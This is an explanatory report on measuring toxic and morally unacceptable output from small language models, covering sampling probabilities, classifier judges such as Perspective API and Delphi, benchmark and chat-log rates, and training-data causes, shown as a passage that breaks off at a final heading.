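# Toxic and morally unacceptable text from small language models, and how critic and judge models are used to estimate its rate

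## What toxic and morally unacceptable mean, and what a rate is

A language model is a program that continues a text. Small ones, which can run on a laptop or a phone, sometimes continue it with an insult, a slur or cruel advice. Developers who worry about this often filter the output with a second model and use a third to estimate how much bad text is left. In *I2D2*, Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022) used the small model GPT-2 XL to write millions of generic statements, which are general claims about everyday things, such as "birds can fly". They filtered these with a model that predicts whether a claim is true, then used Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgements, to estimate that about 1.3% of the generations "may not be morally acceptable".

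### One prompt, many texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, which at the start is only the user's prompt. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

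Suppose the prompt is "My new neighbour is", the model gives "an" a probability of 4%, and after "an" it gives "idiot" 2%. (These numbers are invented.) The insult appears in 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008 of runs, or 8 in 10,000. Someone who runs the prompt five times will almost certainly not see the insult, but a million runs will produce it about 800 times.

So "does this model write toxic text?" is usually a poor question, since for most models the answer is yes if one draws long enough. The better question is how much probability the model puts on such text. Written out, the probability of a whole text *x* after a prompt *q* is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

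P(x | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × P(x₃ | q, x₁, x₂) × …

The rate for that prompt, r(q), is the sum of P(x | q) over every text *x* that counts as unacceptable. There are too many possible texts to compute this sum, so researchers sample texts from the model and estimate r(q) as the fraction that are unacceptable. A rate for the whole model is an average of r(q) over a chosen set of prompts.

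The rate also depends on whether a study counts outputs or prompts. If 1% of the continuations of each prompt are toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 22% for 25 draws and 63% for 100. A study that draws 100 continuations per prompt could therefore correctly report the same behaviour as toxic text in 1% of outputs or for about 63% of prompts.

### Toxic wording and unacceptable content

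Toxic text is rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning. In practice, a study defines toxicity as whatever its scoring tool measures, and for most of the past decade that tool was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It is a toxicity classifier that gives a short text a score from 0 to 1, meant to express how likely readers are to find the text toxic. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, among others.

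Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that this definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, but the instructions for labelling the training data let people mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. The classifier therefore learned a broader concept of toxicity than its published definition describes.

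Morally unacceptable output is text that people would reject on moral grounds, or that a model trained on their judgements would classify as unacceptable, whether or not the wording is offensive. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a model that can be used to assess this property. Delphi has 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It predicts how US crowdworkers would judge a short text and returns verdicts such as "It's okay".

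Toxic text and morally unacceptable text overlap, but either can occur without the other. Four invented sentences show how they differ. The comments on them are based on the definitions, not on tests, and describe what to expect from a toxicity classifier, a moral judge like Delphi and a truth filter like the one in I2D2.

- "Only an idiot pours the milk before the cereal." This is rude and does nobody any harm. A toxicity classifier would probably give it a high score because of one word. A moral judge might object to the name-calling or might let it pass, and a truth filter has no clear fact to work with.
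- "If a dog barks at night, it is best to leave it without water until it learns." The tone is courteous and the advice is cruel. A toxicity classifier has little to react to here, and this is the kind of sentence for which one wants a moral judge.
- "Left-handed people are usually bad parents." A false stereotype in calm wording is the hardest case to predict. A moral judge should reject it, and a truth filter should discard it if it recognises the falsehood. The toxicity classifier could go either way: Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge, but also that early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it names an identity.
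- "Bicycles usually have three wheels." This is false and innocent. Only the truth filter has a good reason to remove it.

I2D2 lists inaccuracy first among the reasons a statement might fall within its 1.3%, followed by being impossible to verify, being too restrictive, and potential toxicity. By this account, the figure isn't a toxicity rate, and some of the statements it counts may be as harmless as the bicycle sentence.

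### What counts as small

A small language model is a text-generating model with up to about ten billion parameters, though this limit is a convention and varies between sources. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 position paper, calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical, which in 2025 covered most models below ten billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), about putting a model inside a mobile app, uses a limit of three billion. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, a benchmark of models on phones, includes any model that fits into 8 GB of memory after quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At four bits each, ten billion parameters take up 5 GB, so the memory limit roughly agrees with the ten-billion limit. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, is small under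 any of these definitions, and the early studies of toxic output used models with between 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

Small models deserve separate attention because many people can run them, and run them often. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* reports that serving a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. People who download open models mostly choose small ones. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing them, put the median size of a downloaded model at 406 million parameters in 2025, up from 326 million in 2023. Automated systems inflate the download counts of small models, so the median probably overstates how much people prefer them, but people clearly still use models of GPT-2's size.

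Phones and laptops now come with small models built in. Apple's current generation includes AFM 3 Core, an on-device model with 3 billion parameters. The Android equivalent is Gemini Nano. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) says it is available on more than 140 million devices. The newest version of Gemini Nano builds on Google's open Gemma 4 models, the smallest of which has 2.3 billion parameters, or 5.1 billion counting its lookup tables.

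Apple also ships a larger on-device model that is a borderline case of a small model, since it stores 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, notes that any script on a Mac with the current operating system can call it. A script can repeat the call any number of times, and the output doesn't pass through a company's server where it could be monitored, so even a low rate can produce many bad texts. If one text in a thousand is bad, a person who asks for ten sentences will probably see none, but a person who asks for a million will get about a thousand. Bhagavatula and colleagues worked at the larger scale, generating ten statements for each of 1.6 million prompts, or about 16 million in total.

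Developers don't always publish a rate. The model card for Gemma 4, by Google DeepMind, reports "minimal policy violations" in safety tests across all model sizes, but it gives no number, so a user can't estimate how many violations to expect in a million outputs.

### Generator, critic and judge

The generator is the model that writes the text. A critic is a classifier that scores generated text so that a developer can discard the low-scoring items. A judge is a model that labels output to measure it. In I2D2, the generator was GPT-2 XL, the critic was the truth filter, and the judge was Delphi. Many recent studies instead use a language-model judge, a general-purpose language model with written criteria in its prompt.

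The same program can serve as both critic and judge. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. This becomes a problem when one classifier both filters and evaluates the same text. If a developer discards every text that scores above 0.5 for toxicity and then counts the remaining texts that score above 0.5, the count will be zero no matter how much toxic text the classifier missed.

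The 0.5 in that example is a threshold, the score at which a text counts as toxic or at which a developer discards it. Counting toxic texts from their scores requires a threshold, and the average score can't replace that count. If a thousand texts each score 0.1, their average is 0.1, but none would count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5.

Once a judge has labelled the output, the share it labels unacceptable is the flag rate. The true rate is the share that would get that label under a human standard chosen as the reference. If the outputs have already been through a critic, the true rate among the survivors is the residual rate, which is what a developer who has just filtered a dataset wants to know. Here are 1,000 invented outputs, sorted both by a judge and by the human standard:

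| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable to the human standard | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Acceptable to the human standard | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The true rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The flag rate is 64 in 1,000, or 6.4%, more than three times as high.

The gap comes from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of truly unacceptable outputs that the judge flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Acceptable outputs outnumber unacceptable ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces 49 false alarms against 15 correct flags, which means roughly three quarters of the flagged outputs are acceptable.

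A flag rate can also match the true rate by luck. A different judge that caught 10 of the 20 bad outputs and wrongly flagged 10 good ones would have a flag rate of exactly 2%, the same as the true rate, despite missing half of the unacceptable text. Nobody could tell this from the flag rate alone.

### What every rate depends on

A rate of this kind is specific to the prompts, sampling settings, threshold and reference standard used to measure it. Changing any of these can change the rate, even if the model stays the same.

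The rate depends partly on the prompts. I2D2's prompts were openings such as "A bicycle has", and its decoding procedure pushed the generator towards short, plain statements. GPT-2 XL would very likely behave differently if it were continuing an angry forum thread, so we can infer little about that use from the 1.3%.

The rate also depends on the sampling settings. The most common one, temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 1 the software uses them as they are. At 0.5 it squares them and rescales, so a token that was a tenth as likely as another becomes a hundredth as likely. The sample call in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card uses 0.5, while Google DeepMind recommends 1.0 for Gemma 4, along with two cut-offs that remove unlikely tokens. The first keeps only the 64 most probable tokens, and the second keeps only as many of those as it takes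 to reach 95% of the probability. If "idiot" falls below a cut-off, the 800 insults per million from the neighbour prompt drop to zero without any retraining. When two models are each run at their own recommended settings, part of the difference between their rates may come from the settings.

Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers chose thresholds study by study and often didn't report them. The score for the same text can also change, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Researchers won't be able to repeat that check after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw will end the service, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition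 Period*.

The reference standard is the hardest of the four to define because it consists of people, and someone has to decide who they are, what question they answer and what happens when they disagree. Bhagavatula and colleagues asked three crowdworkers whether each statement was true, and at least two chose the same label 92.5% of the time. The other 7.5% had no majority, even though the question was factual. If a similar share of moral verdicts were unsettled, it would be several times larger than the 1.3% that Delphi was supposed to measure.

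## How often small models produce toxic text when sampled

Many measurements of toxic output build on *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, September 2020). The paper gave language models the first half of a real sentence from the web, had each model finish it 25 times, and scored every ending with Perspective API. The models it tested are long out of date, but researchers still use its prompts and its two metrics, and GPT-2's results remain a common baseline.

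### The 2020 test

The sentences came from a 38 GB collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because toxic sentences are rare on the web, Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, or 100,000 in all. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, about 12 tokens on average, and scored it separately. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic, while the other 77,000 count as non-toxic.

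At least 27,000 of these non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are openings of sentences that were toxic as a whole, because half of the full sentences scored above 0.5 but only about a fifth of the prompts did. A model that has learned how such sentences usually go will sometimes finish them with toxic text, so the rates below are probably higher than a random sample of web text would give.

The researchers tested GPT-1 (117 million parameters), the smallest GPT-2 (124 million), GPT-3 (175 billion) and CTRL (1.6 billion). CTRL takes a label for the kind of text the user wants, and they ran it once with the label for web text and once with the one for Wikipedia. They sampled at temperature 1 from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, and stopped each continuation after 20 tokens.

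They summarised the 25 scores for each prompt in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. If s₁(q) to s₂₅(q) are the scores for prompt *q*, then:

Expected maximum toxicity = average over q of max(s₁(q), …, s₂₅(q))

Toxicity probability = share of q for which max(s₁(q), …, s₂₅(q)) ≥ 0.5

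Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.1 for toxicity and one scores 0.7. The prompt's mean score is only 0.124, but it contributes 0.7 to the expected maximum and counts as toxic in the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Both metrics depend on the worst of the 25 samples, so both rise as more are drawn. With no prompt at all, GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100.

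| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (117 million) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| CTRL, web label (1.6 billion) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia label (1.6 billion) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
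| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1, but their toxicity scores differ by no more than 0.03 on toxic prompts, and GPT-1 is only somewhat worse on non-toxic ones. The scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are even closer. This is weak evidence about the effect of size because the training data also differed. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on books and designed GPT-3's data to resemble GPT-2's.

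For 1,225 prompts, every model in the table produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or stop partway through a stock phrase, such as "full of-".

### From 25 draws to one

GPT-2's 0.48 is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic text in 25 draws. Someone generating a dataset needs the probability that a single text is toxic, and has to derive it from this figure.

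The simplest case is text with no prompt, where the model sees only a marker for the start of a document. GPT-2 then had a 0.33 chance of at least one toxic text in 25. If each text is toxic with probability *p*, the chance that all 25 are clean is (1 − p)²⁵, so:

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.33, which gives p = 1 − 0.67^(1/25) ≈ 0.016

About 1.6% of GPT-2's unprompted texts were toxic by Perspective's standard. (This is close to I2D2's 1.3% only by coincidence, since that figure comes from a different judge, a larger GPT-2 and much blander prompts.)

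The same calculation for the non-toxic prompts converts a toxicity probability of 0.48 to a rate of 2.6% per text, but here the result is only a minimum, because the formula assumes that every prompt has the same *p*, and prompts differ a great deal. When a prompt already produces at least one toxic text in nearly every batch of 25, a higher rate adds many toxic texts but hardly changes the toxicity probability. For example, if 30% of prompts had a rate of 20% and the rest had a rate of 1.2%, the toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but the average rate per text would be 6.8%.

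The chance that at least one of 25 texts is toxic is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵, where *p* is the chance that a single text is toxic. This function is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its average over varied prompts is never higher than its value at the average *p*. The average *p* must therefore be at least 2.6%. It can't exceed 48%, which it would reach only if 48% of the prompts gave toxic text every time and the others never did. For toxic prompts, GPT-2's 0.88 implies an average *p* of at least 8.1%.

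A simpler method is to draw one text per prompt and count how many are toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) did this in a replication with the smallest GPT-2, using the 2020 sampling settings. Perspective API gave 4.2% of the continuations a score of 0.5 or more.

The 4.2% rate fits the 2020 figures, though how well depends on the prompts. Surana and colleagues took ranges of consecutive entries from the RealToxicityPrompts file and don't report how many prompts they used. In places they call the prompts non-toxic, but they describe the dataset as mostly non-toxic with some toxic prompts. If 22% were toxic, as in the full file, 4.2% would be just above the minimum of 3.8% implied by the 2020 results. If none were toxic, it would be well above the minimum of 2.6%, which is also plausible because prompts vary so much.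 Perspective also changed between the studies, and an update that labelled far fewer of these prompts toxic may have lowered the count. For GPT-2 on this kind of prompt, "a few percent of texts" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

### Current small models

Results for newer models are harder to compare because nearly every study changes the prompts, the sampling or the scorer. In all of these studies, it matters whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. A base model, such as GPT-2, has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained on requests and suitable answers, often including refusals.

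Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared both kinds, mostly at 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used toxic and non-toxic prompts from DecodingTrust, an existing test suite, and scored the outputs with Perspective. These are some of the results they report as "toxicity probability":

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
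| Gemma 7B, base | 20.92% | 98.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.33% | 98.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.58% | 62.79% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.67% | 99.50% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.67% | 79.26% |

These figures aren't comparable to GPT-2's 0.48 and 0.88, because the paper defines toxicity probability as the average toxicity score over many outputs, which differs from the 2020 metric of the same name. That definition is also inconsistent with the paper's own results. Under it, the base Llama model's average score on toxic prompts would be 98.75%, but the reported expected maximum is 0.84, and an average score can't be higher than the maximum.

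The figures look more like shares of prompts than average scores. The paper gives results for seven models on non-toxic prompts, and to two decimal places all seven percentages match a whole number out of 1,200 (2.58% is 31, and 20.33% is 244). A count over 1,200 prompts would produce this pattern, and average scores would almost never do so. If the figures are shares of prompts, the rate per text still depends on how many continuations each prompt received, which isn't given in the method section. The base Llama model's 20.33% would mean a rate of about 20% per text if each prompt had one continuation, but could mean as little as 0.9% if each had 25.

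The comparison between base and tuned models is still valid despite this problem, because both went through the same procedure. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning reduced the figure for non-toxic prompts to about an eighth of its base value, but the figure for toxic prompts only to about two thirds. If these figures are shares of prompts with at least one toxic output, then the average rate per text on non-toxic prompts is at most 2.6% for the tuned Llama model and 4.7% for the tuned Mistral model.

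Harder prompts give much higher rates for tuned models. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, used prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that are mostly hateful by implication, without slurs. They call this a stress test. Perspective scored the following shares of outputs above 0.5:

- Llama 3.2 3B: 33.7%
- Qwen2.5 7B: 37.1%
- Llama 3 8B: 38.3%
- Llama 3.1 8B: 39.5%

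All four models were instruction-tuned. A second comparison in the same paper put the unmodified Llama 3.2 3B at 26.8% instead of 33.7%, presumably because the test items differed.

Safety benchmarks usually give the model a harmful request rather than a partial sentence to complete. *SafetyFlow* (2025), which presents a system for building such benchmarks automatically, reports harmful responses in its "Toxic" category in 2.49% of cases for Phi-4-Mini, 6.90% for Qwen3-8B and 39.46% for GLM-4-9B. The highest rate is about 16 times the lowest, although all three models are tuned, are small by this report's definition and came out within a few months of each other. A model's size, release date and tuning are therefore not enough to predict its rate closely.

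*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found low average toxicity for most current models, but high scores in some extreme cases. This is consistent with the findings above, because the average can stay low when a small share of outputs is very toxic and most are harmless.

Studies also differ in which classifier scores the text and which measure they report. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) tests GPT-2 XL and models of about 7 billion parameters using the 2020 design of 25 continuations and a 0.5 threshold, but replaces Perspective with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) also uses Detoxify, on newer base models such as Qwen3-4B, but reports a toxicity score instead of a share above a threshold. Because the measures differ, readers can compare models within either paper but can't directly compare numbers between the two. A Detoxify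 score of 0.5 also may not mean the same as a Perspective score of 0.5.

Sampling temperature also affects how often models produce toxic text. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B, and a mid-sized GPT-2, drawing three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. A token that is half as likely as the most likely token at a temperature of 1 becomes about a thousandth as likely at 0.1, so the three continuations will often be nearly identical. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model's most likely continuation is toxic, but it reveals little about the rare toxic texts that appear at a temperature of 1.

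A low rate can also mean that a model is too weak to follow the prompt. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 26 models of 124 million to 4 billion parameters on five safety and bias benchmarks. On four of these, an automatic judge scored each response as harmful (0), safe (1) or in between (0.5). A large share of the responses scored 0.5, which is also the score for gibberish and irrelevant replies. This share rose when a model's text was less fluent. The ranking of the models depends on whether these responses are dropped or counted as half safe. A toxicity classifier has no middle category, so it counts gibberish without rude words as clean.

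### Does size matter when training is the same?

Comparing models from different developers makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effects of data and tuning. The Pythia family avoids this problem because its base models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data with other settings held constant. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, gave these models English web prompts of about 400 tokens, sampled ten continuations of each at a temperature of 0.7, and averaged all the Perspective scores. Average toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off.

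Model size had a modest effect on toxicity. Models with at least a billion parameters differed from the smallest by at least 0.3 standard deviations, while the 2.8-billion and 12-billion-parameter models differed by at most 0.1. Jain and colleagues suggest that toxic text is among the rare material that only larger models learn to reproduce. Across base models from all families, size and toxicity were almost uncorrelated (0.015).

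Gehman and colleagues also tested the medium version of GPT-2, which has 355 million parameters and the same training data as the small version. With prompts, the two models were nearly equal, and both had a toxicity probability of 0.47 on non-toxic prompts in this comparison. Without prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.45 for the medium model and 0.33 for the small one, which means that roughly 2.4% and 1.6% of their texts were toxic.

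Older results from large developers point in several directions:

- *LLaMA* (2023) reports that toxicity rose with size within the LLaMA family, especially when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, and suggests that the relation may hold only within a family.
- *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's Gopher models, reports that unprompted toxicity fell with size. Given toxic prompts, however, the larger models matched the prompt's tone more closely.
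- *GLaM* (2021) reports roughly constant toxicity across sizes.
- *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concludes that unprompted toxicity is largely independent of how well a model predicts text.

The Gopher result may explain part of the disagreement. If larger models follow their prompts more faithfully, they will look worse on tests that use toxic prompts but not on tests without prompts. Size still has a small effect compared with training. A 1.4-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on a different web corpus was less toxic than every Gopher model, and *Scaling Language Models* concludes that the choice of data probably matters more than scale. The newer *SafetyFlow* reports nearly the same rate for Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters (6.90% and 6.99%), and for GLM-4 at 9 and 32 billion (39.46% and 38.43%). Switching to a different model family may therefore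 reduce toxic output much more than moving to a larger model in the same family.

A very small model may score low on toxicity because its completions are short and poor. Jain and colleagues suspected this of bloomz-560m, a model of 560 million parameters that had the lowest average toxicity in the multilingual part of their study. Its completions averaged 96 characters, against 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Which of these two models ranks as more toxic also depends on the metric. In widely used languages, bloomz-560m had the lower average score (0.142 against 0.197) but was slightly more likely to produce at least one toxic text in ten (0.272 against 0.264).

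### Recorded conversations

Prompt tests measure how a model responds to text that researchers chose. Logs of real use are closer to what people encounter, but they also reflect how users behave. The largest public log that includes many small models is LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million conversations with 25 models on a free website between April and August 2023. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran every message through OpenAI's moderation service, which detects sexual, hateful, harassing, violent and self-harm content. It flagged at least one message, from the user or the model, in 54,427 conversations (5.4%).

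Zheng and colleagues also give counts for individual models, so readers can calculate shares. The open models in their breakdown have at least 13 billion parameters, slightly above the limit for a small model.

| Model | Conversations | User message flagged | Model reply flagged | Model reply flagged for harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
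| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Most of the flagged replies were sexual, which is why the last column is so much lower than the one before it. A sexual story that a user asked for isn't necessarily rude or hateful, so the harassment column is closer to what this report means by toxic text.

How often a model gives flagged replies depends heavily on what its users send. The larger of the two Vicuna models gave flagged replies about eight times as often as the smaller one, but its users also sent flagged messages seven times as often. The models themselves also differ. Llama-2-13B-chat gave flagged replies about a fifteenth as often as Vicuna-13B, even though its users sent flagged messages nearly as often. Zheng and colleagues attribute differences like this to safety training.

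Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied user messages in the same log's 777,453 English conversations. The share of conversations in which the moderation service flagged a user message for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a 3-billion-parameter model. Small models were at both ends of the range, with 0.56% for llama-2-7b-chat, 0.77% for vicuna-7b and 4.28% for chatglm-6b.

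To check whether these differences arose because some models provoke their users, Zeng and colleagues separated each user's first message, written before the model had produced anything, from later ones. The rate varied far more between models for first messages (0.20% to 7.03%) than for messages that followed a reply (0.34% to 2.26%). Most of the spread must therefore come from who chose a model and what they wanted from it, or from people tailoring their prompts to a particular model, but the log can't be used to separate these two explanations.

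Zeng and colleagues examined 223 messages that the service had flagged for harassment or hate but their own word-pattern detector had not. Only 8.1% were aimed at the model, and most of the rest were requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes. A model that receives more of these requests will produce more toxic text even if it is no worse than other models. In addition, 37.4% of the messages flagged by the word patterns were exact copies of an earlier one, so a single popular template can shift a model's toxicity rate.

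For these reasons, Zeng and colleagues warn against treating this website's rates as typical of ordinary use. Its visitors came to compare and probe chatbots. Someone using a 3-billion-parameter model to summarise email would presumably see far less toxic text, and someone using it as an uncensored role-play partner would see more.

Logs from larger commercial models give rates of the same order. In *WildChat*, a log of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's replies as toxic. They measured 4.12% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, using a random sample of 1,000 examples. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found 3.2% in conversations that users of five commercial chatbots chose to share publicly. For all five chatbots, conversations with more toxic user messages tended to have more toxic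 replies, with rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.66. These rates don't show that small and large models are equally toxic, because the users and requests differed.

The measured rate also depends on the classifier. Zhao and colleagues ran both OpenAI's service and Detoxify on the ChatGPT replies. At least one flagged 6.58% of turns, but both flagged only 2.50%. A manual check found that most texts flagged by only one tool were toxic, so either tool alone misses a good deal of toxic text. Classifiers built for social media do particularly badly on chatbot conversations, according to *ToxicChat* (2023).

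The share of replies or conversations flagged in a log can't be compared directly with GPT-2's 1.6% or 4.2%. GPT-2's figures count 20-token continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. The log figures count whole replies or conversations, mostly flagged for sexual content that users had requested. A longer text also has more chances to contain something objectionable. If each 20-token stretch had an independent 1.6% chance of being toxic, a 200-token reply would contain at least one toxic stretch about 15% of the time.

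## Why language models produce toxic text

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and some of that text is toxic. The training data is therefore a likely source of toxic output, but finding insults in the data doesn't prove that a model learned its insults there, or explain why it produces them in response to some harmless prompts. Researchers have tested the connection by changing the training data and by altering the internal workings of trained models.

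### Toxic text in the training data

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million web documents. Gehman and colleagues scored them with Perspective API and estimated that 4.3%, or roughly 340,000 documents, have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. For an open replica of the corpus, the figure was 2.1%. OpenAI's corpus was the more toxic of the two even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive forums.

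Both corpora consist of pages that Reddit users linked to, and the replica's links can be traced to the forums they came from. At least 212,000 of the replica's documents (3%) came from forums that Reddit has since banned or quarantined (restricted access to). OpenAI's corpus has no record of the forums, so Gehman and colleagues matched its documents against the replica. They found that GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared on the quarantined forum r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared on the banned forum r/WhiteRights. Many of these were ordinary news articles, but documents from such forums were toxic much more often than the rest.

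A document's toxicity score is a crude measure of what a model can learn from it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts web pages into safe, toxic and "topical" (discussing harm without being toxic), and most of its classifier's false alarms were pages that reported on harm. A model can still learn a slur from a news report that quotes it, or from a long, polite page with one abusive comment at the bottom.

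These counts describe GPT-2's training data, but they don't show what it would have generated without the toxic documents. Comparing models helps only a little. GPT-1 was the most toxic model without a prompt, and the books it was trained on also scored high for toxicity, but it differs from GPT-2 in other ways too. CTRL with its Wikipedia label was nearly as toxic as the other models when given prompts, but this doesn't clearly show that a model can be toxic without toxic training data. Gehman and colleagues describe it as trained only on Wikipedia, but by their own account of the set-up it is one model that takes different labels, so it had also learned from other web text.

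### Retraining on toxic or non-toxic text

A better test is to change the training data and see whether the output changes. Gehman and colleagues continued training the small GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents from the replica, using non-toxic documents for one copy and toxic documents for another. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 generated texts is toxic.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
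|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After more non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| After more toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Without a prompt, the rate of toxic text was about 1.6% for the original model, 0.4% after training on non-toxic documents and 10% after training on toxic ones. Since all three models started from the same weights, the choice of documents must have caused the difference. The size of the effect is less certain, because Perspective both selected the documents and scored the output. Part of the improvement may come from the model learning to avoid whatever Perspective scores as toxic, whether or not it is.

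The experiment also can't show what would happen if a model had never seen the toxic documents. Testing that requires training from scratch. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) did this in *IF-GUIDE*, using small models and a billion tokens of the same replica. They trained one version on everything, one without documents that contain words from a banned list, and one without documents that score above 0.25 on the classifier Detoxify. They replaced the removed documents with clean text.

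They also trained a fourth version with a method based on influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example counted for slightly more:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x; θ)

θ is the model's parameters, f is the log probability of a set of toxic continuations, L is the model's prediction error on the training example x, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the error around the current parameters. A high value means that giving x more weight would make the toxic continuations more likely.

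Deleting the documents with the highest values worked poorly. In a model of 160 million parameters, removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by only a third and made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Coalson and colleagues then scored single tokens instead of documents, and subtracted each token's influence on harmless continuations so that common words like "the" would not rank high. They kept the highest-ranking tokens, about 2% of the total, in the training data but penalised the model for predicting them.

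These are the results for the Pythia model with a billion parameters. The toxicity columns again give the chance that at least one of 25 texts is toxic, this time as scored by Detoxify. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Training data | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.335 | 0.848 | 18.7 |
| Without documents containing banned words | 0.260 | 0.637 | 18.5 |
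| Without documents scoring above 0.25 | 0.201 | 0.513 | 18.6 |
| Everything, with a penalty on selected tokens | 0.029 | 0.101 | 22.2 |

Even with the stricter filter, the model wrote at least one toxic continuation for a fifth of the non-toxic prompts. This was close to a best case for filtering, because the same classifier filtered the data and scored the output. The classifier probably missed some toxic text, and a model can also learn insults from documents that are harmless overall. The penalty worked much better, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the small training set caused this. When they applied the penalty to already trained models, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

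### Why removing all toxic text may make a model harder to control

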